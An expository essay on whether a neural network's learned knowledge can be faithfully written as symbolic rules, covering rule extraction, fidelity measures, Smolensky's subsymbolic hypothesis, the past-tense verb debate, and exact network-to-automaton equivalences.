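# Whether the knowledge in a neural network can be faithfully written as symbolic rules

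## What would it mean to write a neural network's knowledge as rules?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple processors whose connections vary in strength. A training procedure sets those strengths, which determine the network's behaviour, from examples. The result is a long list of numbers whose meaning no one has written down. A symbolic rule, by contrast, is an explicit statement, such as "if the patient has a fever and a cough, then test for influenza", whose terms are discrete and have a stated meaning. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy have disagreed about whether anyone can turn the numbers into such rules without distorting the network's knowledge. The dispute began with connectionists, who used networks as models of the mind. Engineers who wrote programs to extract rules from trained networks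 took it up in the 1990s, and researchers who study large language models now face a version of it.

### Units, weights and training

Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) gives a short description of these systems that still applies. Each processor is called a unit, and the number it holds at a given moment is its activation. Each connection between units has a weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them, so an active unit raises its neighbour's activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A user sets the activations of the input units to encode, say, a medical record or a string of letters. Activity then passes along the connections to the output units, whose pattern of activation encodes the answer. Hidden units lie between the input and output units and encode neither the input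 nor the answer.

A typical unit adds up the influences that reach it and compares the total with a threshold. In the simplest case, the unit fires (has an activation of 1) if the total exceeds the threshold and otherwise has an activation of 0. Networks of the 1980s and 1990s commonly used a smooth version, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the total minus the threshold. Activation then rises gradually from near 0 to near 1 as the total increases past the threshold.

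Hidden units matter because a network without them has no internal representation (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*). Such a network can use only the coding supplied by the outside world, which is sometimes not enough. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes a unit that should fire for the English words "wig" and "leg" but not for the non-words "weg" and "lig". If each letter connects directly to that unit, no choice of weights will work. The two words together use the same letters as the two non-words, so the unit's total inputs for the words have the same sum as its total inputs for the non-words. The inputs for both words therefore cannot be above the threshold while those for both non-words are below it. Adding one hidden unit for "w with i" and another for "l with e" solves the problem.

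Nobody has to design those hidden units by hand, because training sets their weights. In the usual form of training, the network receives sample inputs together with the correct outputs. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over many examples. The examples specify what the output units should do, but not what the hidden units should do. The resulting weights are what people usually mean by the network's knowledge, and Smolensky compares their role to that of the program in a conventional computer.

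### Local and distributed representation

How hard it is to read that knowledge depends on what the units stand for. In a local representation, each unit stands for one item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many items. The table shows both representations for three animals, using invented patterns.

| Item | Local coding (units 1, 2, 3) | Distributed coding (units 1, 2, 3, 4) |
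|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| gorilla | 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| goldfish | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

Suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Under the local coding, training strengthens the connection from unit 1 to a unit that stands for liking onions, and nothing changes for gorillas. Under the distributed coding, training strengthens the connections to that unit from units 1, 2 and 4 by, say, 0.3 each. The chimpanzee pattern then sends the onion unit 0.9 more than before. The gorilla pattern sends 0.6 more, because it shares two of the three units, and the goldfish pattern sends 0.3 more, because it shares only unit 4. Hinton and colleagues, who devised the example of the apes and the onions, regard this spillover as one of the main attractions of distributed coding. It is called generalisation when it helps and interference when it harms. If the network later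 learns that other apes dislike onions, further training weakens the connections from the units that all apes share, so the fact about onions comes to depend on the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

No single weight then holds the fact about chimpanzees, and every weight that contributes to it also contributes to facts about other animals. Hinton and colleagues suggest a way to describe the network as rules even so. Each active unit stands for a "microfeature" of the item, and each weight stands for a plausible "microinference" from one microfeature to another. The whole network is then a very large set of soft inference rules, and any given pattern will violate some of them. These are rules of a sort, but their terms need not match any word that people use.

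The same authors warned against treating distributed representations as a rival to production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules. They preferred to see them as one way of implementing such higher-level schemes. Yet they also held that these schemes only approximately describe mechanisms that rely on distributed representations. It is not obvious how the two remarks fit together, since a machine that implements a program in the ordinary sense carries it out exactly.

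### If-then rules, M-of-N rules and rule extraction

An if-then rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion. Several rules with the same conclusion express alternatives. Given "if A and B then D" and "if C then D", D follows either from A and B together or from C alone. An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. "2 of {A, B, C}" replaces three ordinary rules, one for each pair, and a "5 of 10" rule replaces 252. The conditions may include negations, as in "3 of {B, C, D, not E}", an example from Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). They also note that M-of-N rules lose no generality, because a rule becomes a plain "and" when M equals N and a plain "or" when M is 1. The form suits networks well because a unit whose incoming weights are all about equal in effect counts its active inputs.

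Rule extraction means deriving a set of symbolic rules from a trained network. Researchers developed it in response to the complaint that a trained network is a "black box". Towell and Shavlik argued that people can hardly be confident in a network's reliability on real problems if they cannot find out why it makes a particular decision, and that what one network has learned is very hard to transfer to any other kind of system. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, wrote that without some capacity for explanation, the full potential of trained networks might never be realised. Researchers also hoped that readable rules would reveal regularities in the data that nobody had noticed. Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, conceded that the technique had made less impact than it should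 have, although they thought the need for it was greater than ever.

### One unit and two candidate rules

Turning rules into a network is comparatively easy. A unit with weights of 1.0 on inputs A and B and a threshold of 1.5 carries out the rule "if A and B then fire" exactly. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) surveys systems that build whole networks this way, choosing the weights so that activity passing through the network imitates logical inference step by step. Training seldom produces such neat weights. Suppose it leaves the unit with a third, weaker connection, so that the weights on inputs A, B and C are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, with the threshold still at 1.5. Each input is either present (1) or absent (0), which gives eight cases.

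| Inputs present | Total | Unit fires? | "A and B" | "2 of {A, B, C}" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no | no | no |
| A | 1.0 | no | no | no |
| B | 1.0 | no | no | no |
| C | 0.4 | no | no | no |
| A, B | 2.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| A, C | 1.4 | no | no | **yes** |
| B, C | 1.4 | no | no | **yes** |
| A, B, C | 2.4 | yes | yes | yes |

The rule "A and B" matches the unit in every row. The rule "2 of {A, B, C}" treats the three inputs as interchangeable, so it is wrong in the two rows where C and only one of the other inputs are true.

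Fidelity puts a number on this. It is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same output as the network. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, writes it in a form equivalent to

fidelity = 1 − average over inputs x of ℓ(r(x), n(x)),

where r(x) is the output of the rules, n(x) is the output of the network, and the loss ℓ is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ. "A and B" therefore has a fidelity of 100% and "2 of {A, B, C}" a fidelity of 6/8, or 75%.

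That 75% is less impressive than it looks, because the unit is silent in six of the eight cases, so the rule "never fire" also has a fidelity of 75%. The figure also depends on how often each input occurs. If A and B are each present half the time, C is present a tenth of the time, and all three are independent, then the cases where the rule and the unit disagree make up only 5% of inputs. The fidelity of "2 of {A, B, C}" rises to 95%, although neither the unit nor the rule has changed. Checking every case to avoid this dependence is impractical, since a network with thirty yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible cases, so researchers measure fidelity on a sample.

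Fidelity also differs from accuracy, the share of inputs on which the rules give the right answer to the task. Suppose the right answer is "2 of {A, B, C}" but the network has learned "A and B". The rule "2 of {A, B, C}" is then 100% accurate but only 75% faithful, and for "A and B" the figures are reversed. Bewley, following a 2004 critique by Zhou, argues that researchers must choose between the two. They should pursue accuracy if they want to replace the network, and fidelity if they want to keep using it and understand it. In the second case, a rule set that outperforms the network is a bad result because it hides the network's mistakes.

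Leaving the weak connection from C out of the rule "A and B" does no harm, because its weight of 0.4 is too small to change whether the unit fires. But if a fourth input D also has a weight of 0.4, then A, C and D together reach 1.8, and the unit fires without B. It also fires for B, C and D without A, so "A and B" is wrong in two of the sixteen possible cases. Towell and Shavlik trace most errors in extracted rules to the cumulative effect of weak connections that the rules omit. They see the difficulty as keeping such errors small "without simply rewriting the network as a set of rules".

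### Three standards of faithfulness

Fidelity measures only whether the description gives the same answers as the network. Even so, it needs a convention for what counts as an answer. If the unit in the example has a smooth logistic activation, its value is about 0.62 when A and B are present and about 0.71 when C is also present. The rule "A and B" is exact if any value above 0.5 counts as a yes, but it leaves out the difference between 0.62 and 0.71, which may affect a later unit.

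Agreement in concepts requires terms that people understand. If A, B and C are fever, cough and rash, both candidate rules pass, including the one that is wrong a quarter of the time. If the inputs are hidden units in a larger network, even an exact rule may fail. In the distributed coding of the three animals, a rule that began "if unit 4 is active" would cover chimpanzees and goldfish but not gorillas, a grouping that matches no ordinary concept. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, observes that single hidden units in such networks typically do not stand for clear logical entities. Towell and Shavlik avoided the problem by starting from networks whose units already had names, but they had to assume that training did not change what the units meant.

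A description agrees with a network in mechanism when its parts match the causes at work inside the network. An experimenter can test this by changing something in the network and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. Suppose a second network also fires exactly when A and B are both present, but uses a hidden unit that detects "A without B". Its output unit fires whenever A is present unless the hidden unit blocks it. The rule "A and B" describes this network's outputs perfectly, just as it does for the single unit. But if the experimenter switches off the hidden unit, the network fires whenever A is present, with or without B. This result is predicted by the rule "A, unless A without B" but not by "A and B", even though the two rules are logically equivalent.

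By this standard, even the less faithful of the two candidate rules, "2 of {A, B, C}", has some merit. Like the original unit, it adds up evidence from three sources and compares the total with a threshold, though it gives C too much weight. If the unit's threshold were lowered from 1.5 to 1.2, the unit would fire in exactly the cases this rule lists. "A and B" doesn't show that C is connected at all. The rule "fire if 1.0A + 1.0B + 0.4C exceeds 1.5" gets both the outputs and the mechanism right, and with three named symptoms it is readable. With thousands of weights and unnamed units, a rule of this kind would be a copy of the network in another notation.

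The open question is whether a single description can meet all three standards for a network that has learned a distributed representation, and what value a description has if it meets only one or two. Smolensky held that no description of intuitive processing in the concepts people consciously use is complete, formal and precise. In his view, an exact description has to be written in terms of activations and weights, and those concepts do not appear at that level.

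## What did the subsymbolic view claim, and how did its critics answer?

Smolensky distinguished two kinds of processing in people, and his claim that rules fall short applies only to the second. The conscious rule interpreter follows explicit instructions one step at a time, as a beginning physics student does when working through a problem with textbook formulas. The intuitive processor handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and the expert's feel for a problem or a game.

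The distinction rests on what rules are for. Rules written in language suit science, law and organisations because many people can read them, different people can check whether a conclusion follows, and someone with no experience of a task can use them to perform it. A native speaker's knowledge of grammar, by contrast, is private, not completely reliable, and dependent on long experience. The knowledge behind a skill therefore need not take the same form as a legal code.

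Cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that skilled people unconsciously run rules much like those that beginners follow consciously. Smolensky reported that connectionists disliked the results of this assumption because programs built on it were too brittle to match human expertise, and because writing knowledge down as rules seemed impractical in areas such as common sense. He did not try to refute the assumption. He called the connectionist alternative a hunch and thought that any substantial test of it was at least a decade away.

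### The subsymbolic hypothesis

Smolensky stated the alternative in three parts, numbered 8a, 8b and 8c. According to 8a, the state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and a differential equation determines how the list changes over time. The weights are parameters in that equation.

According to Smolensky's hypothesis 8b, the concepts that people consciously use for a task have distributed representations, so no single unit stands for one of them. A symbolic program gets its power from complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings, but a unit can only add up its inputs and transform the sum. If each unit also had a simple meaning, such as that of one English word, the network would be a set of words linked by strength of association, which he thought could never answer questions or judge grammar. He concluded that the complexity must lie in the units'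 meanings. This step is open to doubt, since engineers have built networks that carry out logical inference with units that have stated meanings.

Under Hypothesis 8c, complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are therefore "generally tractable" only at the subconceptual level, the level of single units and weights. A tractable description at the conceptual level, where the terms are the concepts people consciously use, will generally be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

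The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose that the network's state is a mixture of concept patterns,

a = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …,

where p₁ might be the pattern for "cup" and c₁ the strength with which it is present. If each unit's new activation is simply the weighted sum of its inputs, the next state is

Wa = c₁Wp₁ + c₂Wp₂ + …,

where W is the table of weights. Each concept then makes its own contribution whatever the others are doing. An analyst with enough concept patterns to cover every possible state can forget about the units and write exact laws for the c's. Smolensky notes that in such a linear network the laws at the two levels have the same form. But linear networks can compute very little, and most interesting networks pass each sum through a threshold or a smooth curve. Contributions then no longer simply add up. Take a unit with a threshold of 1.5 that receives 1.0 from the cup pattern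 and 1.0 from the coffee pattern. It stays silent for either pattern alone and fires for both together, so the analyst needs an extra law for the combination. With many concepts and many units, the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Typically, Smolensky writes, the analyst can compute the interactions between patterns only approximately.

The words "generally" and "tractable" weaken 8c, because "generally" allows exceptions and "tractable" concerns what an analyst can work out. Smolensky drops both words when he combines the three parts into the subsymbolic hypothesis, which says that the intuitive processor "does not admit" a complete, formal and precise conceptual-level description. If the problem is only tractability, a better method of analysis could supply an exact description, and the hypothesis would reflect only the limits of the methods of 1988, whereas no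 method could supply a description that doesn't exist. The argument from nonlinear units supports the weaker reading better, because an interaction that is hard to compute may still have an exact description.

Smolensky's hypothesis is also about people, so finding exact rules for some trained network would not refute it. He could answer that the network was the wrong kind to model intuition. He accepted that one can translate a symbolic program into a network, and that the result would have an exact conceptual description. Anyone who applies his hypothesis to trained networks in general has to argue separately that they resemble the intuitive processor.

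Conceptual-level descriptions remain possible on his account, but they have at least one of three defects. They may be incomplete, covering only some aspects of the processing; informal, describing complex behaviour only qualitatively; or imprecise, holding only under some approximation or idealisation. He compared the relation between the two levels to that between quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics gives good predictions for large objects, quantum mechanics gives accurate ones at small scales, and a physicist can use quantum theory to explain when classical mechanics works. A theory of networks should likewise explain where rules are a good approximation and why.

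### Soft constraints and the meaning of "coffee"

Smolensky called the knowledge in a single connection a soft constraint. A positive weight from unit a to unit b means that b should be active if a is, and a larger weight makes the constraint stronger. Unlike a hard rule, a soft constraint has no consequences by itself, because other constraints can always outweigh it.

An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary logic. Suppose a unit for "can fly" has a threshold of 1, a weight of +2 from "bird" and a weight of −3 from "penguin". If only "bird" is active, the total is 2 and the unit turns on. If "penguin" is also active, the total drops to −1 and the unit turns off, which cancels the conclusion that the animal can fly. In standard logic, a new premise never cancels a valid conclusion. The rule "if bird and not penguin, then can fly" describes this two-input unit exactly. But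 with thousands of constraints of different strengths, the list of exceptions has no obvious end, and the effect of each weight depends on nearly all the others.

The units in this example still have names, but in the networks that interested Smolensky, the concepts themselves vary. In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, had suggested that one could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee". Smolensky tried this on paper with rough features. "Cup with coffee" might activate units for a hot liquid, a burnt smell, an upright container with a handle, a brown liquid with a flat top and curved sides, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for the empty cup removes the container and leaves the other features.

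The remaining pattern represents coffee as it appears in a cup, including the cup's curved sides and the contact with porcelain. Starting from "can with coffee" or "man with coffee" would leave a different pattern each time, so coffee is represented by a family of overlapping patterns rather than a single one. Here context changes the symbol's internal structure, whereas a conventional symbol stays the same and gets its context from the symbols around it.

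A rule that begins "if there is coffee" treats coffee as a single condition, but the network represents it with many similar patterns. The rule may still work well because, according to Smolensky, the patterns' shared features give them similar effects on later processing, so they function much like one unchanging symbol in a conventional program. The rule fails where differences between the patterns affect the outcome. The example can't show how often that happens, because Smolensky made up the features rather than taking them from a trained network.

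### The electric-circuit model

The fullest example in Smolensky's article of a network that rules can nearly describe is one he and Riley built to answer questions about a single simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a particular resistance increases. Its feature units encode whether the current, each voltage and each resistance has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Other units, which he calls knowledge atoms, encode small combinations of changes that physics allows. One atom might stand for "voltage up, current up, resistance unchanged". Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) is spread across all the atoms whose combinations obey it, and is not written anywhere as a formula.

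To pose a question, the user fixes the feature units for whatever the problem states. The remaining units then change their values hundreds of times. A quantity called harmony measures how well the state of the whole network satisfies its soft constraints. The units behave partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how much. It falls to zero as the computation proceeds. In networks of this family, the long-run odds of one state against another at a fixed temperature are

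e^((H₁ − H₂)/T),

where H₁ and H₂ are the harmonies of the two states and T is the temperature. If the correct answer has a harmony of 2 and a wrong one has a harmony of 1, the odds in favour of the correct answer are about 2.7 to 1 when T is 1 and about 22,000 to 1 when T is 0.1. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network provably ends in the state with the highest harmony, which is the correct answer. In that limit, the laws of circuit physics describe its answers exactly.

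Even the course of the computation looks rule-like, because the parts of the network settle on their portions of the solution one after another, in essentially the same order in which a conventional rule-based program would apply its rules. But outside the ideal conditions, the rules no longer describe the network accurately. If time is short, the network may stop at a wrong answer. If the problem contains a contradiction, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the circuit laws as possible, whereas a strict logical system could deduce anything from the contradiction. If the problem leaves out necessary information, the network gives one of the answers that remain possible.

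By the standards of the previous section, the circuit laws match the network's output under ideal conditions and use terms that people understand. They do not match its mechanism, because no part of the network applies Ohm's law as a step. Riley and Smolensky built the expertise into the network rather than training it, and they chose the atoms so that the laws would hold. The example therefore shows that a system of soft constraints can behave as if it contained hard rules, but not how often training produces such a system.

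A looser case is a network for reasoning about rooms, which Rumelhart, Smolensky and others built from people's descriptions of imagined rooms. It has 40 units for features such as "has a ceiling" or "contains a toilet", and no unit for "bathroom" or "office". Given that a room has a ceiling and an oven, it infers a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer. Its harmony is highest at certain combinations of features, one of which describes a typical bathroom. Smolensky accepts that it is useful to describe the network as having a concept of a bathroom with default contents, but he considers this description informal, perhaps "merely metaphorical".

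Smolensky expected rules to do better where people consciously follow them. There, he wrote, it should be possible to describe the network at the conceptual level with "reasonable precision", and the description should closely match an ordinary symbolic program. In his sketch, a network with a command of language stores an if-then instruction as a pattern of activation. When the condition holds, the part of the pattern that represents it brings back the whole, and the network carries out the action. With practice, the weights change until the network produces the action directly, before the slower retrieval can begin, and it no longer uses the rule. He admitted that nobody could yet build such a network. Even in this case, he claimed only that a symbolic description would be a good approximation, because the network picks the rule by finding the best match in memory, which is an intuitive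 process.

### The past tense of English verbs

The debate of the 1980s centred on a network that did learn. Children who have been saying "went" often switch to "goed" for a while, and they can produce past tenses for invented verbs, such as "ricked" for "rick". Many researchers took this as strong evidence that children unconsciously acquire a rule. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland set out to show that a network containing no such rule would behave the same way. They borrowed a comparison with a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from wax balls pressing against each other, without the rule being stated anywhere in the wax.

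Their network has 460 input units for the sound of the verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stands for a combination of three phonetic features, one from a sound, one from the sound before it and one from the sound after it, such as a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air. Every input unit connects directly to every output unit, giving 211,600 weights and no hidden units. The probability that an output unit turns on rises smoothly with its total input minus its threshold. Training adjusts the weights into each output unit that was wrong.

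Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. The network's performance on the common irregular verbs was good at first and then dropped. Between about round 11 and round 30, incorrect regular forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones. After that the correct forms recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the verbs it had learned.

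They showed why this happens with a much smaller network, which has eight input units and eight output units. Each input activates one unit from {1, 2, 3}, one from {4, 5, 6} and one from {7, 8}. The rule is to repeat the first two and swap 7 with 8, so that 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Of the 18 possible inputs, only 1-4-7 is an exception, and it should stay as it is. After 20 rounds of training on one regular example and the exception, each output unit is right nearly 90% of the time. The training then expands to all 18 inputs. Seventeen of every 18 examples now push the weights towards swapping, and after ten rounds the network swaps the exception too. After 40 rounds it still gets the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it is nearly always right. But the weights that now produce the exception differ from those that first produced it, because they have to work alongside the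 weights for the other 17 inputs. No weight or group of weights corresponds to an entry like "the past tense of 'go' is 'went'".

To see whether the full network had learned something general, Rumelhart and McClelland tested it on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It got more than 90% of the phonetic features right, compared with 50% for guessing. They also had it produce whole words and counted every form whose strength reached a threshold of 0.2. The results for the 72 regular verbs were as follows.

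| Forms that reached the threshold | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Some of the errors follow patterns in English. The network gave "slept" as the past tense of "slip", apparently by analogy with "sleep". It put two endings on several verbs, as in "typted" for "type". Other errors are bizarre, such as "membled", which it produced for "mail" alongside the correct "mailed". It found the right form for three of the 14 new irregular verbs: "bid", "wept" and "clung". Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that children do not apply rules perfectly either. In a classic experiment, kindergarten and first-grade children gave the regular past tense for invented verbs only 51% of the time. This comparison favors the network, however, because Rumelhart and McClelland took its performance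 at the end of training to correspond to the last stage of acquisition, when performance approaches that of an adult.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique in 1988. They objected, among other things, that the network's coding records which triples of neighbouring sounds occur in a word, but not where or how often. In ordinary letters, "banana" and the invented word "bananana" contain exactly the same triples, so a network with this coding codes them identically. Pinker and Prince also attacked the explanation of "goed". The network's performance drops because its training switches suddenly from ten mostly irregular verbs to 420 mostly regular ones, and they denied that children's experience changes in this way. Rumelhart and McClelland had already conceded that their training schedule exaggerated the change, although they noted that children's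 vocabularies do grow explosively at some point.

A broader objection is that the network receives only the sound of a verb, so it must treat verbs that sound alike in the same way. But the past tense of "ring" is "rang" and that of "wring" is "wrung". In ice hockey, a player who hits an opponent with a raised stick has "high-sticked" him, although the past tense of the verb "stick" is "stuck". "High-stick" comes from the noun "stick", and speakers give verbs made from nouns the regular ending whatever they sound like. The computer scientist John McCarthy, a leading advocate of logic as the basis of artificial intelligence, found this example especially telling and credited it to Prince and Pinker (McCarthy (1988), *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*). The example suggests that people use a category, "verb made from a noun", that works like the condition of a rule. A network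 could receive information about a word's origin or meaning as extra input, but one would then have to find out whether it had learned the category or just many individual cases.

McClelland and Patterson, who write from the connectionist side, report that children acquire regular inflection gradually and that both sound and meaning influence it, as network models predict. They reject the theory that the regular rule applies uniformly to any verb stem, regardless of its sound, meaning or frequency, and that children often acquire such rules suddenly. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate, but judged that the model's core ideas had entered many areas of language research, which now paid more attention to statistical structure.

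McMillan and Smolensky tried to combine the two views in *Analyzing a connectionist model as a system of soft rules*, asking whether the past-tense network could be viewed as a combination of separate rules. They sorted the verbs into 11 classes, eight irregular and three regular, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. In the version that worked best, each copy also learned to send zero input to the output units for verbs outside its class. If the training succeeds, adding the 11 tables of weights should give one network that handles every verb, because for any verb ten of the tables contribute nothing and the other supplies the answer.

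They scored each version by subtracting two error rates from 1: the share of output units that should be on but were off, and the share that should be off but were on. The original network scored 0.95 and the sum of the 11 tables scored 0.87, which they thought high enough to give the correct past tense consistently. When they multiplied each table by a number chosen to bring the combined weights as close as possible to the original ones, the score was only 0.52. Many different tables of weights can do the same job, so a table with weights close to those of another won't necessarily behave like it.

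These "soft rules" divide the network's task along lines that linguists recognise. They are still far from symbolic rules, because each one is a table as large as the original network, and nobody can read it as a statement about verbs. McMillan and Smolensky trained the tables from scratch, so the tables' success does not show that the original network contained 11 such parts.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

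The past-tense debate was about one network, but in 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to connectionist models of the mind in general. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged. A network that just activates units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" is in the same state for both thoughts. Its designer can add separate units for "John as subject" and "John as object", but these have nothing in common except the designer's labels, and a network might well have one without the other.

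A network whose states lack constituent structure, meaning real parts in a real arrangement, therefore cannot explain why the two abilities go together. If its states have that structure and its processing depends on it, the network is one way of implementing a symbol system. Psychologists could then describe the mind in terms of the symbols and leave the network to engineers, much as programmers ignore the transistors in a computer.

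Smolensky replied that the argument works only against networks with local representations. In a distributed network, he argued, the pattern for "cup with coffee" has one part for the cup and another for the coffee. These parts are only approximate, since some features, such as the brown liquid touching porcelain, belong to the combination and to neither part alone. They also change with context, whereas the symbols in a symbolic program stay the same everywhere. A distributed network could therefore have constituents without exactly implementing a symbolic program.

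The reply shows that the dilemma leaves out a possibility, but it does not yet explain the facts about John and Mary, because a cup with coffee in it involves nothing like the difference between lover and loved. Smolensky acknowledged that many difficult problems in representing complex structures remained. His later answer was the tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for each element by a vector for its position. Treating the coffee patterns as approximate parts also raises a problem. If they differ enough to make exact rules fail, something has to explain why people's thinking is as orderly as it is, while a symbolic description gives up almost nothing if the differences are too small to matter. Only measurements on particular networks or people can settle how large the differences are and what effects they have.

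Smolensky wrote that it would be "a genuine defeat" for the research programme if valid connectionist models turned out merely to implement symbolic programs that are exact at the conceptual level. He was not worried that an ordinary computer can simulate any of these networks, because the symbols in such a simulation stand for activations and weights, so the simulation gives no conceptual-level account.

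### McCarthy's commentary

McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, was more sympathetic to the general idea. He found it plausible that a level of processing lies between symbols and neurons, and that some events at the symbolic level have causes below it. For example, a person might be able to state a new idea in symbols although only a subsymbolic account could explain how she came to think of it. He was less convinced that the connectionist networks of the day modelled this level. His own research explored the contrary conjecture, that one can program even creativity with symbols. He did not argue for this conjecture, and he noted that Smolensky had not argued for the connectionist one.

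McCarthy's main criticism was about what networks could represent. The room network takes in facts about one room at a time, such as whether it contains a stove. Logicians call properties of a single thing unary predicates. But a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and a small windowless room that adjoins only a bedroom is a closet. To learn such concepts, a network needs inputs about relations between rooms. McCarthy thought that adding these might require building an entirely new network, without reusing any of the old one. He used the term "elaboration tolerance" for the ability to take on new kinds of facts without starting again. A programmer can often add such facts to a set of written rules by adding a line.

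The criticism leaves open whether a network could represent relations, and McCarthy thought it very likely that a subsymbolic system could. But it does expose a gap in the case for soft constraints. Smolensky praised networks for giving sensible answers to incomplete or contradictory questions, where symbolic programs break down. McCarthy replied that breaking down on such questions is only one kind of brittleness. The circuit network can give a sensible answer to a badly posed question about its own circuit, but its weights are of no obvious use for a question about a different circuit.

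McCarthy also questioned Smolensky's assumption that an exact and complete theory would be available at the level of units. He suggested that it might not be, just as the specification of a flip-flop, a simple circuit that stores one bit, is incomplete. He also questioned how much follows from the fact that a network spreads each item over many units. His example was an ordinary computer with a holographic memory, which spreads every stored item over the whole medium but can still retrieve each one by its address. No single place in the memory corresponds to any one instruction, yet the computer runs the same program as it would with ordinary memory, and the program describes it exactly. McCarthy was responding to the philosopher Stephen Stich's suggestion that symbols might not exist, but the example also bears on 8b, because distributed storage alone does not rule out an exact symbolic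 description. The subsymbolic view also requires the claim that the patterns interact in ways that no such description captures.

### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

These arguments leave three positions on how symbolic rules relate to a network. Eliminativism is the view that the rules describe nothing real in the network and that a mature science will do without them. Implementationalism is the view that the network carries out a symbolic program exactly and the units are just the hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn offered this as the best that connectionists could hope for. Limitivism is the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but realise them only approximately. It fits Smolensky's position best. He rejected the aim of replacing symbolic theories and remarked that even if a speaker's knowledge is a mass of connection strengths, the science of language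 should not be a list of those numbers.

An eliminativist would need to show either that rules predict a network's behaviour poorly even under favourable conditions, or that they succeed only by coincidence because nothing inside the network corresponds to their terms. The past-tense network gives the second claim some support, since it has no separate parts for "add -ed" and for "went". But the rule "add -ed" predicts the network's response to most new regular verbs, and this is hardly a coincidence, because the network learned from examples that follow the rule.

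Testing implementationalism requires evidence from inside the network. The network should have a state for "John" that is the same whether John is the lover or the loved, and replacing it with the state for "Bill" should make the network continue exactly as the program predicts for Bill. Any remaining errors should resemble hardware faults, such as noise or a lack of memory, and should not depend on the content. A response like "slept" for "slip" counts against an exact rule, because the error depends on what the verb sounds like. Forms like "high-sticked" are evidence for an exact rule, at least in people, because the verb's sound does not affect its past tense.

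If limitivism is right, a network's deviations from the rules should shrink as conditions approach the ideal, and the equations for the units should predict the deviations that remain. The circuit network passes this test. Its limit is a well-posed problem with unlimited time, and its chance of error grows as the time gets shorter. In the past-tense network, more training nearly eliminated errors on familiar verbs, but the network still failed to produce the correct form for 12 of the 72 new regular verbs, and Rumelhart and McClelland gave no proof that any amount of training would change that. Unless a limitivist says in advance what the limit is, any mismatch between rules and network can pass as an approximation, and the view cannot be tested.

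## Can a network be rewritten exactly as rules?

For several common kinds of network, mathematicians and engineers have proved that a set of rules gives exactly the same output as the network on every input. The proofs apply to different kinds of units, produce rules of different lengths, and use different definitions of a rule. If the strong form of the subsymbolic hypothesis is right, any rules stated in ordinary concepts still only approximate intuitive processing.

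### Threshold units and M-of-N rules

The simplest case is a threshold unit whose inputs are each either present or absent. Its n inputs have 2^n possible combinations, so one can always list the combinations that make the unit fire and write a rule for each. Most of those rules are redundant. If all the weights are positive, one need only list the smallest combinations of inputs that exceed the threshold. For the earlier unit with weak connections from C and D, adding the rules "A and C and D" and "B and C and D" to "A and B" makes the description exact. Negative weights add conditions such as "not E" but change nothing else.

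The result extends to whole networks. Bader and Hitzler, in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, trace it to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 related networks of threshold units to finite state machines. A finite state machine has a fixed list of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. Any such machine can be converted into a network of threshold units with the same input-output behaviour, and vice versa. In Bader and Hitzler's example, a machine enters state 1 if it is in state 0 and reads "b", or if it is in state 1 and reads "a". The network has an "and" unit for each of these two conditions and an "or" unit that fires if either of them does. A network can be converted into a machine by writing a rule for each combination of state and input, because n threshold units have at most 2^n joint states. Fifty units allow more than 10^15 states, so researchers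 who later extracted finite state machines from trained networks hoped to find much smaller ones.

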